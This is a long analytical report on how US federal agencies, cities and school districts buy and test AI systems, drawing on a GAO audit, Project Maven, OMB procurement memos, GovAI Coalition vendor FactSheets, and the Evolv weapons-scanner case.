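The GSA clause is too new to have a record of breaches or failed tests, but federal agencies had been writing their own AI contract terms for years before it took effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 of these purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). One was Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects, including possible targets, in imagery and video. Maven had capable engineers from early on, but its officials told GAO that their first contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable.

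### How GAO chose the purchases

The auditors worked from October 2024 to April 2026. They read 44 contracts and agreements that agencies had awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at five agencies. Four had made the purchases in the table. The fifth was the Department of Commerce, whose standards institute runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates commercial models.

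| Buyer | Purchases in the audit |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Maven; an Air Force chatbot; targeting software for an Army combat vehicle; the Army's AI infrastructure and testing project |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Damage assessment from aerial images; help with writing disaster plans; detection of unusual network activity; face matching at airports |
| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | Support for decisions on benefit claims; seizure detection; screening for suicide risk |
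| GSA | The USAi platform; a chatbot for building maintenance |

GAO picked these purchases for their variety and warns against generalising from them. It found civilian examples in public inventories and news reports, and agency leaders suggested one. At the Pentagon, it worked with officials to choose four from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Because the sample was chosen by hand, nobody can calculate a margin of error for it. Even if the 13 contracts had been chosen at random and four lacked a right to test, the true share across government could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 61%.

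Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to technical experts and had trouble defining requirements and working out how to test AI. GAO sorted the problems that most of the agencies had raised into six groups, then confirmed each group with all five. This is good evidence that officials in different parts of government think a lack of expertise affects how they write requirements and how they choose and supervise vendors. They may also prefer this explanation because a shortage of data scientists is less embarrassing to admit than a bad decision.

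GAO's cases are most useful for showing how a missing contract term or a missing expert can cause trouble in AI purchases. GAO did not test the products or count how many vendors broke a safety term, how many breaches officials noticed, or how many remedies they obtained. It also did not measure any effects. Decarolis and colleagues measured the effect of a competent buyer, but they had no data on AI safety.

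### Maven's early contracts

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the technology as fast as possible. Maven used Agile development, in which programmers deliver software in short cycles and users respond to each version. Maven's approach required weekly deliveries, and officials found that they could not hold vendors to these when the contracts did not clearly define the requirements.

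An earlier review by the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG), *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), was more favourable. It examined four contracts and a cooperative agreement that dated from September 2018 to February 2020. Three of the contracts went to ECS Federal and one to MORSE Corporation, and a group of universities led by Carnegie Mellon University signed the agreement. Maven's staff met contractors every week, read their test reports and inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of testing and fielding. The inspector general concluded that the staff had monitored the work properly but had not formally documented their metrics and procedures.

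The two accounts partly conflict, because DoD OIG also described performance standards and acceptable quality levels in the contract documents. GAO doesn't identify the contracts that the NGA officials had in mind, so the two accounts may concern different contracts. Or the standards may have left out much of what mattered. DoD OIG found that the officials overseeing the work had developed reporting elements beyond those in the contract documents. If those officials found that a model missed 30% of the trucks in new footage, and the contract set no limit on missed trucks, they could ask the vendor for a better model but could not treat the misses as a breach. Maven's staff could test the models, which the benefits agency in the earlier example could not do with its purchase, but they may have lacked a vendor promise like the one that agency had.

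Maven's chief also served as the technical monitor for these awards. The chief understood the technology but was responsible for getting new tools to the military quickly and had a reason to be patient with a contractor that was falling short.

### Metrics, trial contracts and testers

Maven officials say they added increasingly detailed AI requirements to later contracts. They told GAO they were adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on work, so they could compare what vendors delivered with what users needed.

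Choosing those metrics takes some technical knowledge. Suppose a set of test images contains 1,000 vehicles and a model marks 900 objects, of which 810 are vehicles. The model has found 81% of the vehicles (its recall), and 90% of its marks are correct (its precision). If the contract requires only a recall of 90%, the vendor can meet it by lowering the model's threshold for marking an object. The model might then find 920 vehicles but mark 2,300 objects, leaving analysts with 1,380 false detections to dismiss instead of 90. It would be less useful but still satisfy the contract, so a buyer who understands this will also require a minimum precision.

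Maven also gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before making larger commitments. A buyer at this stage can act on weaker evidence than it would need in a dispute, because it doesn't have to prove that anybody broke a promise, although a losing bidder may protest the award. Suppose two vendors' systems make harmful errors in 1% and 2% of cases, and the buyer tries each on 300 cases. The better system will make fewer errors about 80% of the time, the two will tie about 8% of the time, and the worse one will make fewer errors about 12% of the time. Establishing the difference with statistical confidence would take about 1,800 cases for each system, as in the comparison of Claude with a replacement.

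The trial contracts also keep rivals available for a while, which gives each vendor a reason to fix problems the buyer points out. Much of that pressure disappears once one vendor wins the larger contract. The winner can move its best engineers elsewhere or change the model, so that the trial results no longer describe what the buyer is getting. Maven therefore still needed metrics in the follow-on contracts.

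Maven built teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers to make key decisions. Legal, programme and contracting staff also held a two-day meeting on data rights, after which officials said they still needed more training on intellectual property clauses. This collaboration fits Decarolis and colleagues' finding that cooperation within an office accounts for much of the benefit of competence. But GAO's account of the improvements comes from Maven's own officials. NGA says Maven raised the accuracy of its models to match or exceed human performance, but gives no error rates.

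NGA also planned to hire MORSECORP, which had held one of the early Maven contracts, to run independent tests of its AI models and of people working with them. OrangeSlices AI's *In advance of EVERGLADES award, NGA to issue bridge GEOINT AI Models* describes a nine-month contract without competition, with options for another nine months while NGA arranged a larger testing programme. Depending on a single testing company is risky because NGA may have trouble replacing it or noticing its mistakes, but NGA would choose and pay the testers rather than leaving that to the vendor.

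### When Maven changed hands

Maven's imagery programme and the software that most soldiers see have separate contracting histories. In November 2023 the imagery programme became a program of record, an established programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. According to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023), this followed nine months of developing, documenting and approving requirements. The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines detections with other military data, and commanders used Claude through it. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024).

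Responsibility for the two parts was also split. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences, while NGA produced the computer-vision models, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the AI office to assume oversight of the Smart System. Tom's Hardware reports that the Army will manage all Maven contracts. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Feinberg listed almost two dozen steps for officials to complete by the end of September, one of which moved NGA's power to authorise the system to the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

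Unwritten knowledge can disappear in a transfer like this. DoD OIG warned in 2022 that Maven's supervision of its contracts could lapse as the programme grew and staff changed. Maven responded by writing a standard operating procedure, a description of roles and a guide to its purchasing, so its new managers should at least have those documents. Other Pentagon buyers may have less to work from. GAO found that the department's policies did not require officials to record what they had learned from buying AI.

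### Purchases with a missing term or a missing expert

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, bought a generative AI tool to help communities plan for natural disasters. Its officials could not award a new contract in time to meet their deadlines, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. As a result, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve it. Suppose the tool kept recommending flood barriers to towns whose main danger was wildfire. A planner could delete the bad advice from each draft, but FEMA would have no right to make the vendor test how often the mistake occurred.

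FEMA's choice of the faster route was understandable. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, and that agencies that move this slowly "are no longer purchasing innovation". Communities also need their disaster plans before the next disaster. Ideally, an agency that takes the faster route would set aside some staff time to test the tool itself, since it cannot make the vendor do so.

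In a separate purchase, FEMA used a model to assess building damage from aerial images. Officials noticed that it was poor at distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that differed from those in its training images. They told the vendor about these problems but did not document what they said. FEMA later chose to keep the vendor for another 12 months.

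A short written warning could have helped other FEMA offices. Suppose the model is right about 95% of detached houses and 70% of mobile homes. In a county where 5% of the homes are mobile, its overall accuracy is about 94%. In a county where 40% are mobile, accuracy falls to 85%, and most of the errors are on mobile homes. An official there who had seen only the 94% figure might trust the model's assessment and leave some families waiting for help, whereas one who knew about the weakness could send inspectors to the mobile homes first.

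FEMA had also failed to secure the data rights it needed to share the model's output with state and federal partners. Local officials who know the buildings might have spotted errors that FEMA missed. By February 2026, DHS said FEMA had retired both the planning tool and the damage model.

VA officials buying software to assess benefit claims struggled to write effective criteria for comparing bids because they had few technical experts to help them. A panel that cannot judge technical quality may give most of the points for it to the best-written proposal, much as Bowne's interviewees suspected at the Pentagon. VA officials also found the department's standard security terms inadequate and were writing more comprehensive ones. They told GAO that standard language for the whole government would help.

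Agencies also need experts after they award a contract. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency, another part of DHS, relies on specialists to check whether the network-monitoring system it bought detects threats efficiently. Its officials said a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed some of their work on the purchase.

VA's SoKat tool searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis staff could respond. VA retired it in January 2023, before it went into production, after deciding that it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. This is a fairly good example of buying AI, because the department found out that the tool was a poor buy before veterans came to depend on it. But officials recorded no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Even a list of the answers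 that SoKat misclassified would have given the next team some useful test questions.

GSA set no requirements for its building-maintenance chatbot. It had bought software for tracking equipment, and the vendor offered the chatbot as an extra. If the chatbot gives a technician the wrong instructions for a boiler, GSA may have trouble identifying any promise that the vendor broke. GAO warns that agencies that accept AI features without contract terms covering AI run a higher risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

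Price is much easier to judge than performance. One proposal for targeting software for the Army's new infantry combat vehicle included a licence fee of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army rejected it. Officials only had to multiply the fee by the number of vehicles to see the problem, whereas checking whether the software identified targets correctly would have required images, experts and a test.

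### USAi and testing before a commitment

GSA has more of this testing capacity than most civilian buyers and applies it to USAi, where other agencies can use several companies' models. Officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models and track the results over time. They also test several products for reliability before awarding contracts longer than one year. New versions often cost much more than old ones, and the tests help GSA decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

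If a model tests badly before the award, GSA can buy another one without proving a breach. GSA also wants to pay for USAi by usage instead of buying a licence for every employee, mainly because it expects most employees to use the platform only lightly. Usage pricing should also make it cheaper to move work to another model when test results change.

Sharing tests saves agencies from repeating the same work. If a good test takes 400 hours to build and run, 40 agencies testing the same model separately would need 16,000 hours, while GSA can test it once and share the results. The saving applies only to abilities that all the agencies need, such as summarising a document. A model might do that well and still give claimants the wrong rule on overlapping disability and housing benefits. GSA's officials accept that high-impact uses need additional testing and continued monitoring, and an agency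 with such a use will have to provide people who know the agency's rules.

GSA's Chief AI, Information, Privacy and Cybersecurity Officers worked together on USAi. They developed contract language on who owns the data and how much of users' conversations vendors can see, and reused terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases. USAi is encouraging because it shows that one office can compare models for many others. However, GAO gives no test scores and no case in which a vendor lost its place on the platform because of a poor result, so it is hard to tell how much the testing has protected users.

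### What the budget office requires and encourages

The GSA clause covers only language models, so it would not have helped FEMA with its damage model or VA with seizure detection. Two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 cover AI more broadly. M-25-21 deals with how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 with how they buy it.

The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Its strictest rules are for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Software that assesses a veteran's benefit claim could easily qualify, while a chatbot that only gives an office's opening hours would not. For high-impact uses, agencies must complete an impact assessment and follow minimum risk management practices,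 and M-25-22 requires their contracts to ensure that those practices are followed. An agency can waive a requirement, but it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

The purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), mixes binding requirements with advice.

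| Subject | What M-25-22 requires | What it only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before award | Test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" | Seek detailed demonstrations in realistic conditions |
| Testing during use | Include terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Base the frequency on the programme's needs |
| Test data | Use data the agency has defined in any independent evaluation | Keep the data from the vendor and make it resemble real use |
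| Access | Have the vendor provide the access and time needed for an independent evaluation | Consider a test environment on the agency's own network |
| The vendor's own tests | Describe the vendor's testing procedures in the contract | Prioritise documentation that helps track performance |
| New versions | No general performance requirement | Set standards that a new version must meet, and require a return to the old one if it fails |

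GAO lists testing before award as something agencies are only encouraged to do, but the memorandum uses the word "must". The difference may be small in practice, because an agency without testers can argue that a test was not practicable.

Hiding test data from the vendor is only recommended, but it is important. If FEMA chose 500 damage photographs and gave them to the vendor in advance, it would meet the requirement to use its own data, but a good score would be weak evidence of how well the system would work after the next hurricane.

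An agency may also let the vendor do the testing where that is "most appropriate". It must then monitor the work closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Agencies without their own testers are the most likely to choose this option and the least able to reproduce the results. They could still ask for the individual test cases and have their own caseworkers check a sample.

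M-25-22 does not specify a remedy for a failed test. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to have vendors monitor performance and correct unacceptable behaviour, and to reward good results, but an agency can ignore this advice and still comply. The memorandum tells agencies to assemble teams with expertise in areas such as data, cybersecurity, law and procurement, but it provides no money to hire data scientists for agencies that have none.

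M-25-22 exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it does not cover NGA's purchases for Maven. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the Pentagon's own testing manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Courtney also points out that there may be little time to use the test data. Under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memo, a primary criterion for purchases is whether new models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, but the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks.

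### Compliance with M-25-22

Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to bring their purchasing policies into line with M-25-22. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency later extends them. All 44 awards GAO examined predate the memorandum, so the audit cannot show whether the memorandum has led to better contracts or more testing.

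GAO did assess how well prepared agencies were to share what they had learned about buying AI. M-25-22 says they should contribute to an online repository run by GSA, which could hold useful contract clauses and other resources. The Pentagon, DHS, VA and GSA were not ready to do this because none of their policies required officials to collect lessons systematically. Officials at all the audited agencies said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. The four agencies agreed to change their policies, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. These commitments are little evidence of compliance with the testing rules, and GAO's evidence ends too early to show how many agencies were following them by late 2026.

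The Biden administration's version, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), would have given the budget office more information. It required each agency's chief AI officer to report progress and problems on one of its main requirements within 180 days, and it called for lessons from both successful and unsuccessful purchases. M-25-22 requires no similar progress report. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents this approach as removing "burdensome agency reporting requirements", and small agencies have better uses for their few AI specialists than writing reports. But a much shorter report would show whether agencies use their testing rights. Each agency could state how many of its AI contracts include such a right, how many systems it tested that year on data the vendor had not seen, and what it did about those that failed.

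## What AI vendors disclose to American cities

Many city governments that buy AI have nobody who could test it, so they often ask the vendor to describe its system in writing. Many agencies do this with a form from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies. San José, California, started the group in 2023 after companies hesitated to tell the city how their products handled privacy and data, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* web page. Other agencies had the same complaint, and about 50 of them met that November. StateScoop reported that by April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in 900 agencies, and that San José planned to turn it into an independent nonprofit.

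### Disclosure in place of testing

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* consists of 23 open-ended questions for the vendor. They cover the data behind the system, its measured performance, its biases, and the conditions in which it works badly. They also cover whether a customer can stay on the current model after an update, and whether the agency may read any study of the system's accuracy. An official without technical training can send these questions and may be able to use a frank answer. If a vendor admits that its translation tool is unreliable on legal terms, a city clerk knows not to use it for eviction notices.

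The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes a template Vendor Agreement that a city can attach to its contract. Its ten provisions cover matters such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The agreement also requires the vendor to supply a FactSheet and keep it up to date, which gives the city a right to that information. Without such a term, a FactSheet is only self-attestation, and the vendor may have no obligation to update outdated answers. But even with the term, if the vendor writes only that its system is highly accurate, the city has no figure to enforce.

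Small governments had good reasons to start with disclosure. A town would need staff time and money to test a permit-checking tool, but it can email the FactSheet to a vendor, who can reuse the answers for other customers. San José uses the form as one step in a longer review. Kim and Kesari report that its Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk purchases quickly. For a high-risk system, the office carries out an impact assessment and requires a FactSheet, and testing and monitoring follow. A small town that copies only the form goes without the impact assessment, testing and monitoring.

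### What the completed forms contain

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that vendors submitted to the coalition by October 2025. The coalition had hoped to receive 200 by March of that year, although vendors may have sent others directly to cities. Two reviewers with expertise in AI evaluation scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed about several subjects. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

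Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score for intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a metric. (The paper also gives the number with the lowest evaluation score as 22, but its detailed discussion uses 21.) No FactSheet earned the top score for performance. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city could not compare one product's figure with another's.

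These scores measure how much the vendors wrote, so a product may work well even if its vendor left the performance box empty. The coalition's own review mainly checks that a form is complete, so it does not establish whether a product works well either. The sample contains only companies willing to join a disclosure scheme, and other vendors may well reveal less. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its activities, so they probably did not set out to make the form look bad.

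### What a buyer would need to use one answer

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" in its FactSheet. A city reading this does not know how many questions the vendor tried. The system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99% if it got 18 out of 20 questions right, but the range narrows to 88% to 92% if it got 900 out of 1,000 right.

The city also needs to know how the vendor counted questions that the system declined to answer. If a chatbot answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 630 right, its accuracy is 90% on the questions it answered but only 63% on all the questions asked. As in the benefits agency's test, the city also needs to know where the questions came from, who marked the answers and which version of the system produced them.

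An official can request all of this in one email. If the reply is unconvincing, the 90% figure is still useful because the city can test it. During a trial, staff could ask the system 50 real questions and mark the answers, which would take just over a working day at ten minutes each. They might decide in advance that ten or more errors count as a failure. A system that is really 70% accurate would then fail about 96% of the time, and one that is really 90% accurate about 2% of the time.

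This test is far too small to tell 88% from 90%, but it would expose a large exaggeration. A claim of "high accuracy", which appears in another FactSheet, is too vague for the city to check. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* recommends a paid pilot before full deployment, which would give staff the access they need for a test like this.

### Why vendors hold back

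Many vendors assume that anything they write for a government will reach their competitors through public records laws. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". The worry is greatest for small firms without much legal support. The coalition also publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry where agencies look for products, which gives vendors a reason to treat the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Another answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which may interest a busy department but doesn't show how many errors the reports contain.

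Some vendors, like the integrators covered by the GSA clause, build on another firm's model and may not know what data that firm used to train it. This is a fair reason to say little about training data, but not to have no performance results.

Vendors that publish honest figures can also look worse than those that publish none. The maker of one office chatbot disclosed that 79.5% of its answers were both correct and relevant, against a target of 90%. It may lose a sale to a rival that simply claims "high accuracy". If buyers assumed the worst about every missing number, vendors with decent results would have a reason to publish them. But buyers would have to know which omissions matter and be ready to reject a product they want.

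Kim and Kesari propose requiring vendors to complete a fact sheet before they can win or renew a state contract. This would give vendors a stronger reason to respond, particularly at renewal, when the state can still decline to renew. The requirement would achieve little if vendors could simply answer "high accuracy", so the state would have to require a result, a description of the test and the number of cases.

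### Disclosure that grows out of a relationship

People on both sides told Kuehnert and colleagues that the FactSheet can still be useful as the start of a working relationship in which the vendor reveals more later. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers but made an honest attempt, because it trusted the city not to treat the form as a "gotcha". The city and the vendor could then discuss the gaps and work on the system together.

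A city can use even a weak answer to ask a better question. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A city could ask who reviews the outputs, how many each person checks in an hour, and how often reviewers overrule the system. If they almost never overrule it, either the system is very good or they are not paying much attention, and checking a small sample of their decisions would help show which.

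*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a vendor of autonomous drone technology that was open about its system's limitations. The city used this information to keep the technology out of settings where its accuracy was low. In that case, disclosure probably made the system safer to use, even though the city had not discovered the weakness itself. The researchers did not count how many vendors disclosed more after submitting a FactSheet, and their interviewees were already involved with the coalition or with evaluating AI.

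A good relationship can also make a city reluctant to complain, and a vendor has less reason to disclose a flaw that would end the contract. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise cities not to rely on FactSheets for rigorous technical evaluation, and the coalition not to base a quality certificate on them alone. They suggest adding independent audits, pilots and system testing, and having governments share how products performed after purchase. Sharing would be especially cheap, because a town that has used a chatbot for a year already knows things about it that aren't on any form.

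### Purchases that bypass review

A FactSheet helps only if somebody asks for one. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract, so it has several chances to request a FactSheet or add the Vendor Agreement. The researchers conclude, from the interviews rather than a count of purchases, that cities acquire most of their AI in other ways. Employees buy cheap products with a government purchasing card, sign up for free tools or accept donations. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have negotiated, and vendors add AI features to software that a city already uses.

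A procurement director said that spending limits are meant to sort purchases by risk, on the assumption that expensive projects are the riskiest. The price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do, though the assumption is sensible for purchases like office furniture. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its vendor. An IT leader there said that departments could buy technology below the limit without his office knowing, which leaves the city unable to test any AI systems bought this way.

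Piggybacking saves work but spreads the original contract's omissions. According to Kim and Kesari, more than four in five state AI contracts in one national dataset came through a single cooperative purchasing programme. They also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from three states, and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The contracts may cover these subjects more than the percentages suggest, since there were about 200 transparency provisions, or nearly one per contract on average, and about 90 on fairness and accountability. The figures do not show how many contracts had none.

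### Staff who cannot read the answers

Cities that got answers from vendors often struggled to use them. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model's predictions account for, but nobody there knew what value was good enough. No single threshold would suit every purchase, since a rough forecast may be fine for planning library staffing but dangerous for deciding which bridge to inspect. Some interviewees wanted an outside body to vet products for them. Staff in another city bought a chatbot without ever discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

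Reviewers' authority to stop a purchase mattered as well as their knowledge. One city required an AI review before any purchase and had decided in advance that "proprietary" was not an acceptable answer to basic questions about performance. When a vendor gave that answer, the official in charge refused to buy the product. She could apply this rule without understanding the system. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

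Cities have less bargaining power after they sign. One contract entitled the city to only five support calls. Some cities still found a remedy. One stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Cancelling is much harder when the unwanted feature is part of software the whole city uses every day.

Staff in one city developed their own metrics for a gunshot detection system because the vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure them. A city can compare such a system's alerts with what police officers find at the scene. This reveals false alarms more readily than missed shots, since officers might not visit a place where the system gave no alert. Four of the 19 interviewees had evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job. The sample leaned towards large cities, so small towns probably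 do less.

### What a buyer can correct for itself

A city that finds a fault may not be able to make the vendor fix it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what a buyer can do without the vendor, using records from a public college in Ontario. The college's software predicts which new students will complete their programmes, and advisers contact the students it marks as at risk. The college can adjust the predictions but cannot change the model. The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica from the college's data. They tried six methods for correcting predictions after the model has made them, and measured the results on 42,138 students.

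Before any correction, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. The table shows how three of the methods changed that gap. The last column gives the share of international students who did not succeed but whom the system had marked as likely to succeed, so no adviser would have contacted them.

| Correction | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling international students missed |
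|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 56.3% |
| Switch borderline predictions in favour of one group | 71.3% | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| Replace predictions that appear biased | 75.6% | 95.6% | 77.3% |
| Set thresholds so that about half of each group passes | 47.0% | 43.6% | 8.7% |

Two corrections widened the gap they were supposed to close. As the researchers set them up, both treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, but that group was international students, whom the model already favoured. The third correction nearly removed the gap and missed few struggling students, but only by marking more than half of all students as at risk, far more than the college's advisers could help.

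McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve dashboard figures while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. In another of their tests, a method made the model recognise successful women and successful men at rates within half a percentage point of each other, but it did so by predicting success for almost everybody. The share of struggling women the model missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men it missed rose from 41% to 73%.

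Institutions in this position seem able to detect a correction that goes the wrong way, although the paper argues that they cannot. The researchers detected it using predictions, group labels and outcomes, all of which the college holds, so an analyst there could compare the gap before and after a correction. It is harder to determine why the model treats the groups differently and how large the gap should be. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in completion rates, which the study cannot separate from bias. The replica may also make different errors from the vendor's system, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

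Most cities would find this kind of correction even harder. The college gets a numerical score for every student and later learns who finished. It also has data scientists, who built its models on a purchased platform. A city's chatbot produces text instead of scores, and usually nobody records whether a resident who got a wrong answer went on to lose a benefit. Software that ranks benefit claims by their risk of fraud is closer to the college's system, because investigators eventually decide whether a claim was honest. But the city learns this only for the claims it investigates, unless it also checks a random sample of the others.

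## AI weapons scanners in American schools

School staff learn about a weapons scanner's false alarms every morning, when they open a bag and find a laptop, but they learn about a missed knife only if somebody later finds or uses it. School districts do not normally employ anyone who could measure how often a scanner misses weapons. By late 2024, Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, had put its Evolv Express scanners into more than 800 schools in 40 states, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law. When the scanners fell short of the company's advertising, the FTC gave some districts a right to cancel that their contracts lacked.

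### How the scanner works and what the sensitivity setting does

Students walk between the Express scanner's two upright sensors without stopping or emptying their pockets. The sensors use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). If software classifies an object as resembling a weapon, a screen marks where the object is on the student's body. Unlike an ordinary metal detector, which reacts to metal in general, Express is meant to let keys and phones through.

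Some harmless things look like weapons to the sensors. A knife may contain less metal than a ring binder or a laptop. Suppose the software scores everyone who walks through on how weapon-like their belongings are. Scores for unarmed students follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The curves for students with knives and students with guns have the same width but are centred on 1.5 and 3 respectively. The sensitivity setting is the score at which the alarm sounds. These invented numbers give the following results for a school of 1,500 students, nearly all of them unarmed.

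| Alarm sounds above | False alarms each morning | Knives missed | Guns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low sensitivity) | 100 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 463 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0 (high sensitivity) | 750 | 7% | 0.1% |

The lowest sensitivity setting catches most guns with little disruption but misses half the knives. The highest setting stops half the students at the door. If each check takes 20 seconds, checking 750 alarms would take more than four hours of staff time, or over an hour for four guards.

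Changing the setting reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the company has to make the scanner better at distinguishing knives from binders. If an improved version gave knives an average score of 2.5, the school could cut false alarms from 750 to about 240 while still missing 7% of knives.

Some schools use a different product, software that searches camera footage for visible guns. Omnilert's system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed a classmate. The pistol never came into view of the cameras running the software, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). A district could test the software thoroughly on video clips and still not discover which corridors it doesn't cover.

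### The sales claims and the stadium test

The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised that its scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Together, these claims implied that schools could largely avoid the trade-off in the table.

Evolv also had a test report to show customers. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. The next year, Evolv released a favourable 25-page report from the centre but withheld a 52-page version. The longer version became public only because somebody mistakenly sent it to IPVM, a security research company, in response to a public records request. According to NBC Chicago, it showed that the scanner detected most guns but missed two micro-compact handguns on two attempts,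 and detected knives only 58% of the time.

The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that Evolv's scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, or about ten misses. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 78%. Even this small test refutes a claim to detect all weapons, though, because a single miss is enough to do so. The testers said Evolv should tell potential clients about the misses.

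Evolv's marketing called the centre a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A test prepared this way isn't independent, and a district reading the 25 pages could not have known about Evolv's involvement.

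Evolv had a reasonable case for withholding some results from the public, since a list of the handguns that get through would help anyone planning an attack. It could still have shown buyers the full report in confidence, and school boards would not have needed an engineer to understand that the scanner missed ten of 24 knives.

### The stabbing in Utica

In March 2022 the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for its 13 schools. Blad (2023) reported in Education Week that the district spent $3.7 million. According to WIBX 950, a local radio station, the board approved the purchase after Bruce Karam, the superintendent at the time, said at a meeting that the system would stop all weapons from entering the schools.

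On 31 October a 17-year-old walked through the scanner at Proctor High School without setting off an alert (The Intercept (2023)). He then stabbed an 18-year-old classmate several times with a knife reportedly seven inches long. A board member, Bob Cardillo, told WOUR that he understood the machine had not been calibrated to detect knives. If he was right, the scanner may have worked as configured, but the board had bought it on the understanding that it would stop every weapon.

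School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity. The false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo's report on the FTC's court filing. The filing also describes a scanner that missed an off-duty police officer's gun and one that reacted to a lunchbox. The next superintendent, Brian Nolan, said staff had since found three more knives on students the scanners had let through. The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with metal detectors and decided to phase out the rest. Nolan thought the scanners were better suited to stadiums, where the main aim is to prevent a mass shooting, than to schools, which also have to keep out knives.

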